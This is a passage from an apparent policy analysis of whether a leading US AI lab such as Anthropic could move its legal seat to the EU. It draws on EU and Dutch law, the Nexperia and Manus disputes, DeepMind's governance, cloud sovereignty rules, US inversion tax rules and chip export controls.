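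That definition doesn't mention a company's seat either. The Cologne opinion treats foreign companies that do business in the US as potentially covered, but orders under Section 702 are secret, so outsiders can't easily check how the government applies it to these companies. If Fernlab plc ran its chatbot from Texas, its American subsidiary would be an obvious company to receive an order. If it ran the chatbot only from Dublin, US agencies would have more trouble forcing it to help, although they can also spy abroad without a provider's cooperation.

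European law limits the transfer of personal data under foreign orders, regardless of where a lab has its seat. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, though the company may have another legal ground for the transfer. Article 48 already applies to Anthropic's data about its European users. Whether its parent is in Delaware or Dublin, a lab that receives an American order can therefore face conflicting obligations under US and EU law.

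### The EU's blocking statute

The EU adopted its blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, in 1996 after the United States threatened to penalise foreign companies for trading with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute does four main things for the companies it protects:

- It forbids them to comply with the American laws listed in its annex, unless the Commission gives permission.
- It stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws.
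- It lets companies sue in Europe to recover losses that the laws cause them.
- It requires them to tell the Commission when the laws affect their interests.

The statute covers companies incorporated in the EU, including European subsidiaries of American groups. Fernlab Ireland therefore already has this protection, but its parent, Fernlab, Inc., does not. Moving the parent's seat to Dublin would bring it under the statute too, but not the American subsidiary that runs the servers in Texas.

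The bigger problem is that the list contains only American laws on Cuba and Iran. The EU last expanded it in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and brought back sanctions. The Export Control Reform Act, the CLOUD Act and FISA aren't on it, so the statute would not have forbidden Anthropic to obey the June order even if the company had its seat in Ireland. The Commission can propose additions through a fairly quick procedure, but the 2018 changes took effect about two months after it adopted them, which would have been too slow in June.

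Adding the export law could also expose a lab to punishment whichever government it obeyed. The US government would threaten Fernlab's managers if they kept the model running for Europeans, and an EU country could fine Fernlab plc if it turned the model off. American courts can order a company to act even if a foreign law forbids it. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French law against handing evidence to foreign courts didn't stop an American court from ordering French companies to produce it.

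The EU Court of Justice dealt with this kind of dilemma in *Bank Melli Iran* (C-124/20) in December 2021. Telekom Deutschland, a German phone company, had cancelled the bank's contracts without giving a reason in 2018, shortly after the United States reimposed sanctions on the bank. The company's parent group made about half of its revenue in the United States.

The Court held that the statute applies even if no American official has ordered the company to do anything. A European company may end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying an American law the statute lists, the company must prove otherwise. This makes it harder for companies to comply quietly with American sanctions.

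But the Court also held that cancelling the termination must not hurt the company disproportionately. National judges must weigh the statute's aims against the losses the company might suffer in the United States, and consider whether it asked the Commission for permission to comply. A lab with its servers, investors and most of its staff in the United States could make the same argument as Telekom, and would probably have more to lose.

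## Does the country of the seat decide who controls the company?

The country of the seat usually doesn't decide who controls the company. It makes the rules for appointing and removing directors, but the people who hold the votes decide whom to appoint. In an emergency, a home government or its courts may be able to override the owners. A Dutch court overrode the Chinese owner of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, and Nexperia then lost control of its factories in China.

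A European seat wouldn't move Anthropic's managers, so decisions affecting Europeans wouldn't necessarily be made on European soil, though Kugler's petition promised they would be. Nor would a new seat change who else has power over the company. If Fernlab's parent became a Dutch company, its mostly American shareholders would still choose the board, and the American cloud company that rents it chips could still end the contract. Dutch law would mainly matter in a dispute among the people in control, for example if two groups of shareholders each claimed to have appointed the board.

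### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes simple, cheap chips for cars and household electronics. It was once part of the Dutch company Philips. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Wingtech's controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

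#### The Dutch intervention

The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, including Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia. Dutch court records show that American officials had warned the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to get an exemption.

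On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which the government had last used in 1952. His order let him block or reverse decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European business, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). For a year, Nexperia needed his permission to move parts of the business or dismiss its executives, according to its *Update on company developments* (2025). The government accused Zhang of improperly transferring money, technology and production assets to a foreign entity.

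A week later the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam took control away from Zhang and Wingtech. It suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. Members of Nexperia's board had brought the case, and the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the government had no part in it.

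Wingtech still owns the shares through a subsidiary, but it can't vote them while the case continues. The court left the subsidiary one share so it could attend shareholder meetings and receive information, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

In February 2026 the court kept these measures in place and ordered an investigation. It found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly. Nexperia's European managers had accused Zhang of ordering silicon wafers from another firm he owned, in far larger quantities than Nexperia needed. There were also signs that, with sanctions approaching, Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues and had restricted the European managers' powers.

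#### China's response

On 4 October 2025 China's commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese company and its subcontractors from exporting certain chips. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Europe but sends them to Asia, where workers cut them up and package them as finished chips. The head of the Chinese company told Yicai Global that about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from one plant in Dongguan (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*). Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America.

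China relaxed the ban in November as part of a trade truce with the United States, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. Karremans then suspended his order. So although the Dutch government had started the intervention, the chips moved again largely because of a deal between two other governments.

The court's measures stayed in force, but the Chinese subsidiaries stopped obeying the managers in Nijmegen. Nexperia (2026) accuses the subsidiaries of refusing to pay other parts of the group, opening unauthorised bank accounts and taking the company seals, the official stamps that make a Chinese company's documents binding. Whoever holds the seals can sign contracts in the company's name. The subsidiaries found other suppliers of wafers and restarted the Dongguan plant.

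#### Rival court orders

In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in a Dongguan court, demanding 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of its control over Nexperia. In August the court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company, along with their stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia has since told Wingtech that it is suing in Amsterdam for $2 billion, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

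On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in Dongguan and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Breaching most of these obligations carries a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to a Wingtech filing summarised in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. But Wingtech still owns a valuable Dutch company, so the Netherlands probably has something to seize if it doesn't pay.

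The court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake in Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials proposed a split in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outsiders would control the rest. The officials say they aren't currently trying to divide the company or sell a majority of it. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, thinks the two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

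Nexperia has removed its five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts because it no longer controls them. It reported one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Those losses equal 58% of its $2.04 billion revenue for the year.

#### What the Dutch seat was worth

The seat mattered a lot in the Netherlands. The Enterprise Chamber could suspend Zhang and take away Wingtech's votes because Nexperia is a Dutch company. If it had been a Chinese company with a factory in Nijmegen, the minister might still have been able to protect the factory's output, but a Dutch court could not have replaced the parent's board. The European operations kept running under managers whom Wingtech could not dismiss.

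The Dutch court had no similar power in Dongguan. Nexperia's Dutch managers were formally in charge of the Chinese companies, but the local managers controlled the plant, held the company seals and had the support of their own government.

Something similar could happen to a lab that moved only its seat. Suppose an Amsterdam court suspends the chief executive of a Dutch Fernlab because he plans to release a dangerous model. The new director flies to San Francisco, where the engineers still take orders from the old chief executive and won't give her the passwords. She would have a better chance of taking control than Nexperia's managers had in China, because American courts normally apply the law of a company's home country when deciding who its directors are. But an order from the US government could still stop her from taking the model to Europe.

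She would be in a much stronger position if Fernlab already had a copy of the weights in Amsterdam. Nexperia couldn't copy its Dongguan plant, and it is still building replacement capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

### Manus

A government can also claim authority over a company that has moved its seat to another country. Manus is an AI agent, a program that independently carries out tasks such as research or building a website. Its founders moved the business from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion, and China later ordered the deal reversed, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

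China intervened in the sale, although on paper the deal had little to do with China. The buyer was a Delaware company, and the company that publicly represented the seller was Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd. of Singapore, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would look into the deal. In March the authorities barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026).

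On 27 April China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it. Its published decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

The decision doesn't name the law behind it either, so lawyers have inferred the law from the office that issued the decision. That office reviews foreign investments for national security risks under the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since 2021. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks this is probably the first publicly reported use of the Measures to prohibit a foreign acquisition in AI (Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*).

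The Measures cover direct and indirect foreign investment within China, so China had to treat Manus as at least partly a Chinese business. O'Melveny, an American law firm, notes that the decision refers to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company. The firm believes a business that moves abroad can still come under Chinese review if its founders, core technology or research facilities have ties to mainland China.

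That theory could cover almost any company with Chinese founders, and because China gave no reasons, nobody can tell how strong a company's ties to China have to be. But even if their legal argument was weak, the Chinese authorities had some hold over the deal because two founders were in China and couldn't leave. Singapore, the home country of the company that ran Manus, had no comparable hold over the founders.

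Manus had at least moved its business to Singapore. An American lab that moved only its seat to Europe would leave much more behind.

### Google DeepMind

An American owner can limit a European lab's independence, as Google did with DeepMind. Google bought the London start-up in 2014. The founders stayed in charge and tried for years to get more independence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought a single corporation shouldn't control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing.

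DeepMind's English seat didn't help its founders gain more independence from Google. English law allows structures that would have provided it, but Google owned the shares and would have had to consent. Google also funded DeepMind, and in 2019 its corporate group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed.

The British government didn't have much control over the lab either. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies voluntarily committed to publish information about their models' risks and how they manage those risks. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, but didn't publish the model's safety document until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its promise. *TIME* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, the government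 body that tests advanced models, had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had gone through thorough safety checks. The parliamentarians could do little more than complain, because Britain had no law that required DeepMind to publish a safety report, even though it was an English company with its main office a few miles from Parliament. The EU and California have since introduced such duties for the largest developers, including foreign labs.

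In August 2026 Google moved DeepMind's leadership to California. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had run the lab from London, became its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab day to day from Mountain View and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). Google says Hassabis chose to step back to concentrate on science. The change also came after delays to models and several prominent departures, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

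Google didn't need to change DeepMind's English registration to do this. DeepMind had both its legal seat and its managers in London, which is more than Kugler's plan would guarantee for Europe, but Google could still move the decisions to California.

DeepMind is a subsidiary, though, and Kugler wanted to move Anthropic's parent company. A European Anthropic would have no parent company that could order its managers back to California. But its own directors could decide to run it from there, and the shareholders and the trust that choose those directors would probably still be mostly American.

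### How European rules define control

European officials know that local registration doesn't prove local control. When they want to keep sensitive data away from foreign governments, they also check who owns a company, who runs it and who supplies it.

#### SecNumCloud

France has a security label for cloud providers called SecNumCloud. French government bodies normally have to use a provider with this label, or an equivalent one, for their most sensitive data. The current requirements, which the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI published in 2022, include these conditions:

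- The provider must have its legal seat, central administration and main establishment in the EU.
- No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the capital or votes.
- Shareholders from outside the EU may not hold more than 39% together.
- They may not have a veto or the right to appoint most of the board.

Suppose an American cloud company owns 20% of a French provider and a Japanese bank owns 15%. Together they hold 35%, so the provider can qualify. If a Canadian pension fund then buys 5%, the total rises to 40% and the provider can no longer qualify.

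Anthropic would fail this test even if it moved its legal seat to Paris, because its central administration would still be in San Francisco. The co-founders' company, with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, would also have more than twice the limit for a single shareholder. To qualify, Anthropic would have to move its administration and change who controls it, as well as move its seat.

#### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

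The European Commission proposed a similar test for the whole EU on 3 June 2026, nine days before the US government's order to Anthropic. In its proposal, the Commission warns that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors", meaning actors from outside the EU, could disrupt services in Europe (European Commission (2026)). The Commission had considered borrowing a test of "effective European control" from defence policy, according to Bertuzzi (2025).

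The proposed law would sort cloud and AI services into four levels. Public bodies would work out which level each of their activities needs, then buy a service that meets it.

| Level | What it asks of the provider | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores and processes data in the EU | Yes |
| 2 | Shows that it is independent of third countries and discloses its software suppliers | Possibly, if it separates its European business from the rest |
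| 3 | Is owned and controlled in the EU, with staff who are generally EU citizens | Only if the Commission recognises the United States |
| 4 | Meets the ownership rule without exceptions and controls all its software | No |

The exception at Level 3 requires the provider's home country to have data protection that the EU considers adequate and to keep its own market open to European cloud companies. The country must also be unable to force providers to degrade or disrupt a service, according to William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*. The June order to Anthropic makes it hard to argue that the United States meets that condition. William Fry also considers Level 3 closed to an American company acting alone because of the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data held abroad.

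Moving the seat would not be enough to reach Level 3 either. Auditors would ask for a list of the provider's shareholders and look at its board and voting rules, according to ComplexDiscovery. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* explains that the provider's relevant subcontractors must generally be free of third-country control too. A Dutch Fernlab that rented its servers from an American cloud company could therefore fail because of its supplier, even if Europeans owned all of Fernlab's shares.

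At Level 4, the strictest level, no third country, or company based in one, may have effective control over how the provider's software is designed, developed or maintained, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). If a model counts as software under this rule, a European cloud provider couldn't offer Claude at Level 4 as long as Anthropic's researchers in California develop it.

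These levels would cover only part of the market. The Commission expects about a fifth of public-sector computing work to need Level 2 and about 1% to need Level 4, according to William Fry. Private companies such as the Munich software firm could keep buying whatever they liked. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the law and may change the conditions.

In *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, the law firm CMS objects that ownership and place of establishment are "blunt" measures of the risk of foreign interference. The objection has some merit, because a European-owned company can depend entirely on an American supplier, while an American-owned one may have European staff who could keep the service running without help.

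*Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, makes the more practical objection that Europe can't realistically insulate itself from foreign law and suppliers because it needs foreign chips, advanced models, software and finance. That is a good argument against requiring Level 4 for most services, but the Commission doesn't propose that. For a small number of state functions, a government may reasonably accept a weaker model if nobody abroad can switch it off.

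### American clouds with European subsidiaries

Three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to the proposal, as quoted in Fierce Network's *Sovereignty plays starring role in EU plan to triple data center capacity*. The three largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are all American. They have responded to European worries by offering services they call "sovereign".

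Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. A group of German companies runs it, and their managing directors are EU citizens and their staff live in the EU. Amazon says the cloud can keep running even if it loses its connection to the rest of the world, and that European staff would have access to a copy of the source code in an emergency.

Amazon still owns the German companies, so critics, including European competitors who want the business for themselves, call such services "sovereignty washing". Under German law, the shareholders of a GmbH, the usual form of private company, can normally give its managing directors binding instructions and dismiss them at any time. The German seat therefore gives Amazon a legal way to control the companies. The directors may refuse an instruction that would break the law, so European data protection rules give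 them some protection against orders from Amazon.

The practical arrangements may matter more than the German registration. If the US government ordered Amazon to shut the service down, staff in Brandenburg would have to do it. They could refuse, and a German court could back them, but they would be disobeying their employer, and nobody has tested this.

Microsoft made a different promise in April 2025. It said it would challenge in court any government order to suspend its European cloud services, and would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost the case. This is a promise by the owner, and the US government could punish Microsoft for keeping it.

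In France, Google has given up ownership of the service. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software in its own French data centres and received the SecNumCloud label in December 2025. Unlike Amazon, which can instruct its German directors, Google can't instruct the directors of S3NS. But S3NS still needs Google's updates, because without them its software would gradually become outdated and insecure.

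An AI lab could make a similar arrangement by licensing its weights to a European company, which would run the model on servers in Europe. If such a company had been running Fable 5 in June, it could have kept serving the Munich firm, at least until US officials found a way to pressure it. But labs are reluctant to let others hold their most valuable weights, and an export control could stop them from sending the next model. The European company would then control a model that fell further behind with each new release in California.

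## Could a leading US lab move its seat to the EU?

A leading US lab could move its legal seat to the EU if its directors and shareholders agreed, and no American law forbids it outright. If the managers, staff and owners stayed in America, the United States would still tax the lab as an American company. If the lab tried to move its work too, it would find only a small part of the computing capacity it needs in Europe, and the US government would have more ways to stop the move.

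### Three ways out of Delaware

In a conversion, Fernlab, Inc. would remain the same legal person, with the same contracts and debts, but would swap Delaware's company law for another country's. Delaware allows this if the board proposes it and the holders of a majority of the votes agree. Until 2022, every shareholder had to agree. The new country must also allow the conversion. Luxembourg does, but Ireland and Germany generally allow it only for trading companies from other European countries.

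Fernlab could also merge into an existing EU company, which would take over everything Fernlab owns and owes. Delaware again requires the board's approval and a majority vote. But the EU's rules on cross-border mergers cover only European companies, and many member states have no procedure of their own for absorbing an American one.

Large companies therefore usually put a new parent on top:

1. Fernlab's lawyers register a new company, Fernlab plc, in Dublin.
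2. Fernlab plc sets up a small subsidiary in Delaware.
3. The subsidiary merges into Fernlab, Inc., which survives. Fernlab's shareholders get shares in Fernlab plc in exchange for their old ones.

Fernlab, Inc. keeps its staff, contracts and servers, but now has an Irish owner. The board and shareholders with a majority of the votes must approve this too. The medical device maker Medtronic became Irish in much this way in 2015, when it bought Covidien, a competitor based in Dublin. Medtronic's managers still run the company from Minneapolis.

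At Anthropic, the trust generally elects most of the board, so the directors it elects could refuse to propose a move. If the board did propose one, the founders' company could win the shareholder vote alone with its 50.1%, unless Anthropic's charter requires a separate vote by some class of shares. OpenAI would need the support of directors appointed by its Foundation. It would also have to notify California before moving its own headquarters or the Foundation's out of the state.

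### Anthropic's public benefit and its trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and converting to a European company would end that status. Some European countries offer a replacement. Since 2019 a French company has been able to write a social mission into its articles and call itself a *société à mission*. An independent body must then check whether the company is pursuing the mission, a check Delaware doesn't require. Ireland has no equivalent, although an Irish company can put a purpose in its constitution.

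If Anthropic, PBC came under a new parent company, it would remain a public benefit corporation, but the parent would be its only shareholder. Investors in the parent would normally lose the right to sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose, unless the parent's own rules gave them a similar right.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar problem. It elects directors through a special class of shares in the Delaware company. After a move it might be choosing the board of a subsidiary while the parent's board made the decisions. The parent would have to give the trust matching rights, and that is easier in some countries than in others:

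- **Germany** lets a public company reserve at most a third of the shareholders' seats on its supervisory board for particular shareholders to fill, so the trust couldn't appoint a majority.
- **The Netherlands** lets a public company give someone the right to make binding nominations. Shareholders can reject them by a two-thirds vote representing more than half of the capital.
- **Ireland** leaves more to the company's constitution, which could probably give the trust's shares much the same rights as they have now.

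So moving to Munich could weaken the body that is supposed to keep Anthropic to its mission.

### The tax rule on inversions

An inversion is a deal in which an American company gets a foreign parent but keeps mostly the same owners, usually to pay less tax. Congress passed Section 7874 of the tax code in 2004 to discourage inversions. How it applies depends on how much of the new parent the American company's shareholders received for their old shares.

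| Old shareholders' stake in the new parent | How the United States treats the parent for tax |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | As an American company |
| At least 60% but less than 80% | As a foreign company, but the group can't use certain tax breaks for ten years |
| Less than 60% | As a foreign company, without these restrictions |

Suppose Fernlab is worth $90 billion and combines with an Irish software company worth $10 billion under Fernlab plc. Fernlab's old shareholders get 90% of the new parent:

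$$\frac{90}{90 + 10} = 90\%$$

That is above 80%, so the United States taxes Fernlab plc as an American company, even though it is Irish under company law. Ireland might want to tax it too. Fernlab would need a partner worth more than $22.5 billion to get below 80%, and one worth more than $60 billion to get below 60%.

Money from the European investors Mieves hoped to assemble wouldn't help with this test, because the calculation generally leaves out shares that the new parent issues for cash. Groups with at least a quarter of their staff, payroll, assets and income in the parent's new country are exempt, but no leading US lab comes close to that in any EU country.

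The rule doesn't prevent a lab from moving its legal seat. It may even make a purely legal move cheaper, since American shareholders generally owe no tax on exchanging their shares if the new parent still counts as American, but usually owe tax if it counts as foreign. An early employee whose Anthropic shares cost $1 each and are worth the offering price of $83 could then owe about $19.50 a share in federal tax, at the top rate of 23.8%, without selling any.

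The government can also tighten the rule at short notice. In 2016 the drug maker Pfizer planned to become an Irish company through a merger with Allergan worth about $160 billion. Pfizer's shareholders would have kept about 56% of the combined company. The Treasury changed how it counted Allergan's shares, which would have raised that percentage, and two days later the companies called off the merger.

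### Langdock's move to Germany

One AI company, Langdock, moved its parent company from the United States to the EU in 2026, but it is much smaller than Anthropic and was German to begin with. The Berlin start-up sells businesses a platform for using AI models from several labs.

German start-ups often make a Delaware company the parent of their German one, which lawyers call a US flip. According to Osborne Clarke's *Quick bite US Flips*, American investors are most comfortable with American company structures, and a US parent can make it easier to list shares in New York or sell the business to an American buyer. In March 2025, Lennard Schmidt, chief executive of the German AI start-up Langdock, called the US "more dynamic when it comes to AI than Europe" and said moving there was still an option (Tech.eu's *German AI startup Langdock mulls US move* (2025)).

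In June 2026 it became widely known that an American company, Langdock Inc., owned all of Langdock's German business. This was awkward because Langdock's customers want AI that complies with European rules. By September it had a German parent. Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) called the move "highly unusual" and put its cost in the millions. Part of that cost may be tax, because an American corporation normally owes tax on the gain in value of a subsidiary it hands over. Langdock says it wants to become a European "hyperscaler", a provider of computing on the scale of Amazon or Microsoft, and plans to invest in its own data centre, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Start-up Langdock verlegt Sitz nach Deutschland* (2026).

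The Swiss lawyer Martin Steiger (2026), in *Langdock wieder unter deutscher Flagge, aber wer kontrolliert das KI-Startup?*, found that a ready-made German company, renamed Langdock Holding SE, took over all the shares in the operating company, Langdock GmbH, from the American parent. The GmbH still runs the service. An SE, or *Societas Europaea*, is a type of public company under EU law that needs at least €120,000 in capital (Riesenhuber (2012), in *European Company (Societas Europaea)*).

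It is less clear who controls Langdock. The company says founders and employees based in Europe hold 80% of its shares. Steiger found that the three founders hold more than 75% directly and indirectly, but they hold some of it through two trust companies, so the economic owners could be other people. Langdock still names two American investors, General Catalyst and Y Combinator, as its main venture backers.

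Langdock also still depends on American suppliers. According to Steiger and Von Gunten in *DAT431 KI-Dienst Langdock*, its data-processing contract lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, though they use infrastructure in Europe for the service. Steiger doubts that this dependence bothers most customers. He thinks they want to use American AI and feel confident that they are complying with regulations.

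Codesphere, a cloud software company from Karlsruhe, made the same kind of move. It made an SE the parent company of its group and converted its American employee share plan into stock options in the new parent, according to YPOG, the law firm that advised it. Many of its customers are public bodies and large companies that care about digital sovereignty.

Both companies moved their parent to the country where they had started, whereas Anthropic would be moving its parent away from its staff. An SE wouldn't suit that move, because EU law requires an SE to have its head office and registered office in the same member state. If an Anthropic SE were registered in Berlin but run from San Francisco, Germany would have to make the company fix the mismatch or wind it up. The SE is the only company form that would support Kugler's hope of bringing decisions to European soil, but using it would mean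 giving up his plan to leave the American operation as it is.

### Why Leicht thinks Europe can't poach a lab

In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht described leading labs as "fairly thin wrappers around available compute", meaning that a lab is only as competitive as the chips it can use. He was writing a week after Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he argued that Europeans who hoped to attract the company mistook a leading lab for a group of engineers who might prefer Paris to San Francisco.

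Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at one project in the United States, with more capacity from Google and a separate $50 billion data centre deal. All the EU's public supercomputers together had roughly 57,000 AI chips, according to Leicht, so the Amazon project alone would have more than 17 times as many.

The comparison is rough because chips differ in speed and the European figure leaves out private data centres. But American companies control most of Europe's cloud market, so many of those data centres wouldn't make a lab independent of the United States.

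The EU's planned "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres, would narrow the gap. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November that Europe planned seven for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Each needs at least 100,000 chips, Euronews reported in April, so the seven would need at least 700,000, which is still fewer than Anthropic's Trainium2 chips alone. Leicht expected the first gigafactories to open no earlier than 2028, and most of the chips would have to come from the United States.

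A lab that changed only its legal seat wouldn't need any of these chips, because it could keep renting servers in America. Europe's shortage would become decisive if the US government responded by cutting off the lab's access to those servers. Leicht thought it would, because the Pentagon had treated Anthropic harshly before the company had even considered leaving. The June order makes his guess more plausible, since it showed the government was willing to use export controls against Anthropic, though for a different reason.

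#### The share offering

Leicht also thought Anthropic wouldn't risk its share offering. Anthropic wanted to be the first of the big AI companies to list, and a move would have meant reassuring investors again, perhaps for a "lukewarm" listing in London in late 2027.

That part of his argument is now out of date. Anthropic completed its offering in November 2026, so a move can no longer put it at risk. Investors paid about $93.5 billion for the shares, more than twice the planned cost of all seven gigafactories, and no European government could easily have replaced that money.

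A company can choose its legal seat and its stock exchange separately, but he also treated them as a single choice. Orrick's *U.S. Listings For German Scale-ups* (2026) explains that a European company can list directly in New York without becoming a Delaware corporation. An Irish Anthropic could therefore keep selling shares to Americans. It probably wouldn't qualify for the lighter reporting rules that apply to many foreign companies, because most of its shareholders and managers would be in the United States.

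The attraction of American capital is a weaker objection to moving the seat than the need for American chips. Capital would still matter if investors expected the US government to retaliate, since a lab that might lose its servers would be a worse investment wherever it was registered. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent it chips, and both have large government contracts to protect.

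### How Washington could limit a European lab's computing

According to an opinion piece in *The Recursive*, an online technology magazine, governments "only need to control one critical link" to influence an AI company (The Recursive). Washington already controls such a link for chips outside the United States, because it can refuse to license their export or attach conditions to how the buyer uses them.

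Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries without ever importing one. The Commerce Department's rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies, in force since 19 November 2026, addresses this by regulating the chips, so the company running the data centre has to get permission.

Headquarters do matter under American chip controls. Since 2023 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, has looked at where a buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so that a Chinese company can't avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore. In countries such as Brazil, the November rule also exempts buyers with an American headquarters or parent.

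If Fernlab plc wanted to build a data centre in Brazil, it might lose that exemption. This would depend largely on whether officials took "headquarters" to mean the registered office in Dublin or the managers' offices in San Francisco. If they took it to mean the managers' offices, a company that moved only its seat might keep the exemption.

The rule doesn't restrict European labs that serve their own customers. BIS could write a similar rule against those labs, but that would mean treating allies' companies like Chinese ones, and American chipmakers and cloud providers would lose business.

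Servers inside the United States are harder to control this way, because nobody exports the chips. Leicht thought the government could "quite easily" control remote use by a foreign lab, and quickly stop its American subsidiary from using Amazon's servers. The first claim was too confident in March, since BIS's position then was that remote use generally isn't an export. The second is more doubtful, because Fernlab, Inc. would remain an American company, and when its American staff use a server in Texas, nothing leaves the country. The government might have to pressure Amazon informally, or send another letter like the one in June and rely on the company to obey it.

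The US government could also try to stop the move. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews deals that give foreigners control of American businesses, and the president can block them. Under its rules, though, a company registered abroad isn't foreign if Americans ultimately own most of its equity. An Irish parent with mostly American shareholders would probably escape review. If European investors took control, the committee could examine the deal.

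The tax rule works similarly. Fernlab can avoid much of the trouble if its owners and business stay American, but then the move changes little except which company law applies to it. As its ownership and business become more European, it triggers more American rules.

### A gradual move

Leicht thinks public offers like the one Mieves proposed do harm. The US government knows Anthropic can't realistically leave, so an offer gives the company no bargaining power. It also pushes Anthropic to reject the idea publicly to avoid looking disloyal, which makes quieter cooperation harder. The letters from Mieves and Pröll didn't lead to a move, and there is no clear sign that they provoked retaliation.

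He does think that American labs could gradually place a sizeable minority of their computing, business and government work in allied democracies. Canada and a broad group of European countries, ideally with Britain, would ask the labs what they need and offer it together:

- long-term government contracts, including for security work
- investment from pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and large established companies
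- faster permits for data centres and power plants, and lower corporate taxes
- preferential access to European chip-making equipment
- exceptions from copyright and data protection rules, so that labs could train models as freely as in America

This is more realistic than poaching a whole company, because each step can go ahead without the others and the labs want more computing capacity anyway. Hosting that capacity would also give a government some leverage over the lab. But a data centre in France needs the same American chips as a gigafactory, so the US government could slow the plan. Leicht accepts this, and would consult the US government and let it limit which technology could leave the US.

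The exceptions from copyright and data protection rules are harder to defend. Leicht includes them because a lab might otherwise open large European offices but keep its most important work in California. That is a real risk, but Europeans would give up some of the legal protections that Kugler wanted a European Anthropic to respect. A government could offer the contracts, permits and investment without the exceptions, and see how much computing that attracts. None of this would require a lab to change its legal seat.

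## What makes a lab cooperate with a government that is not its own?

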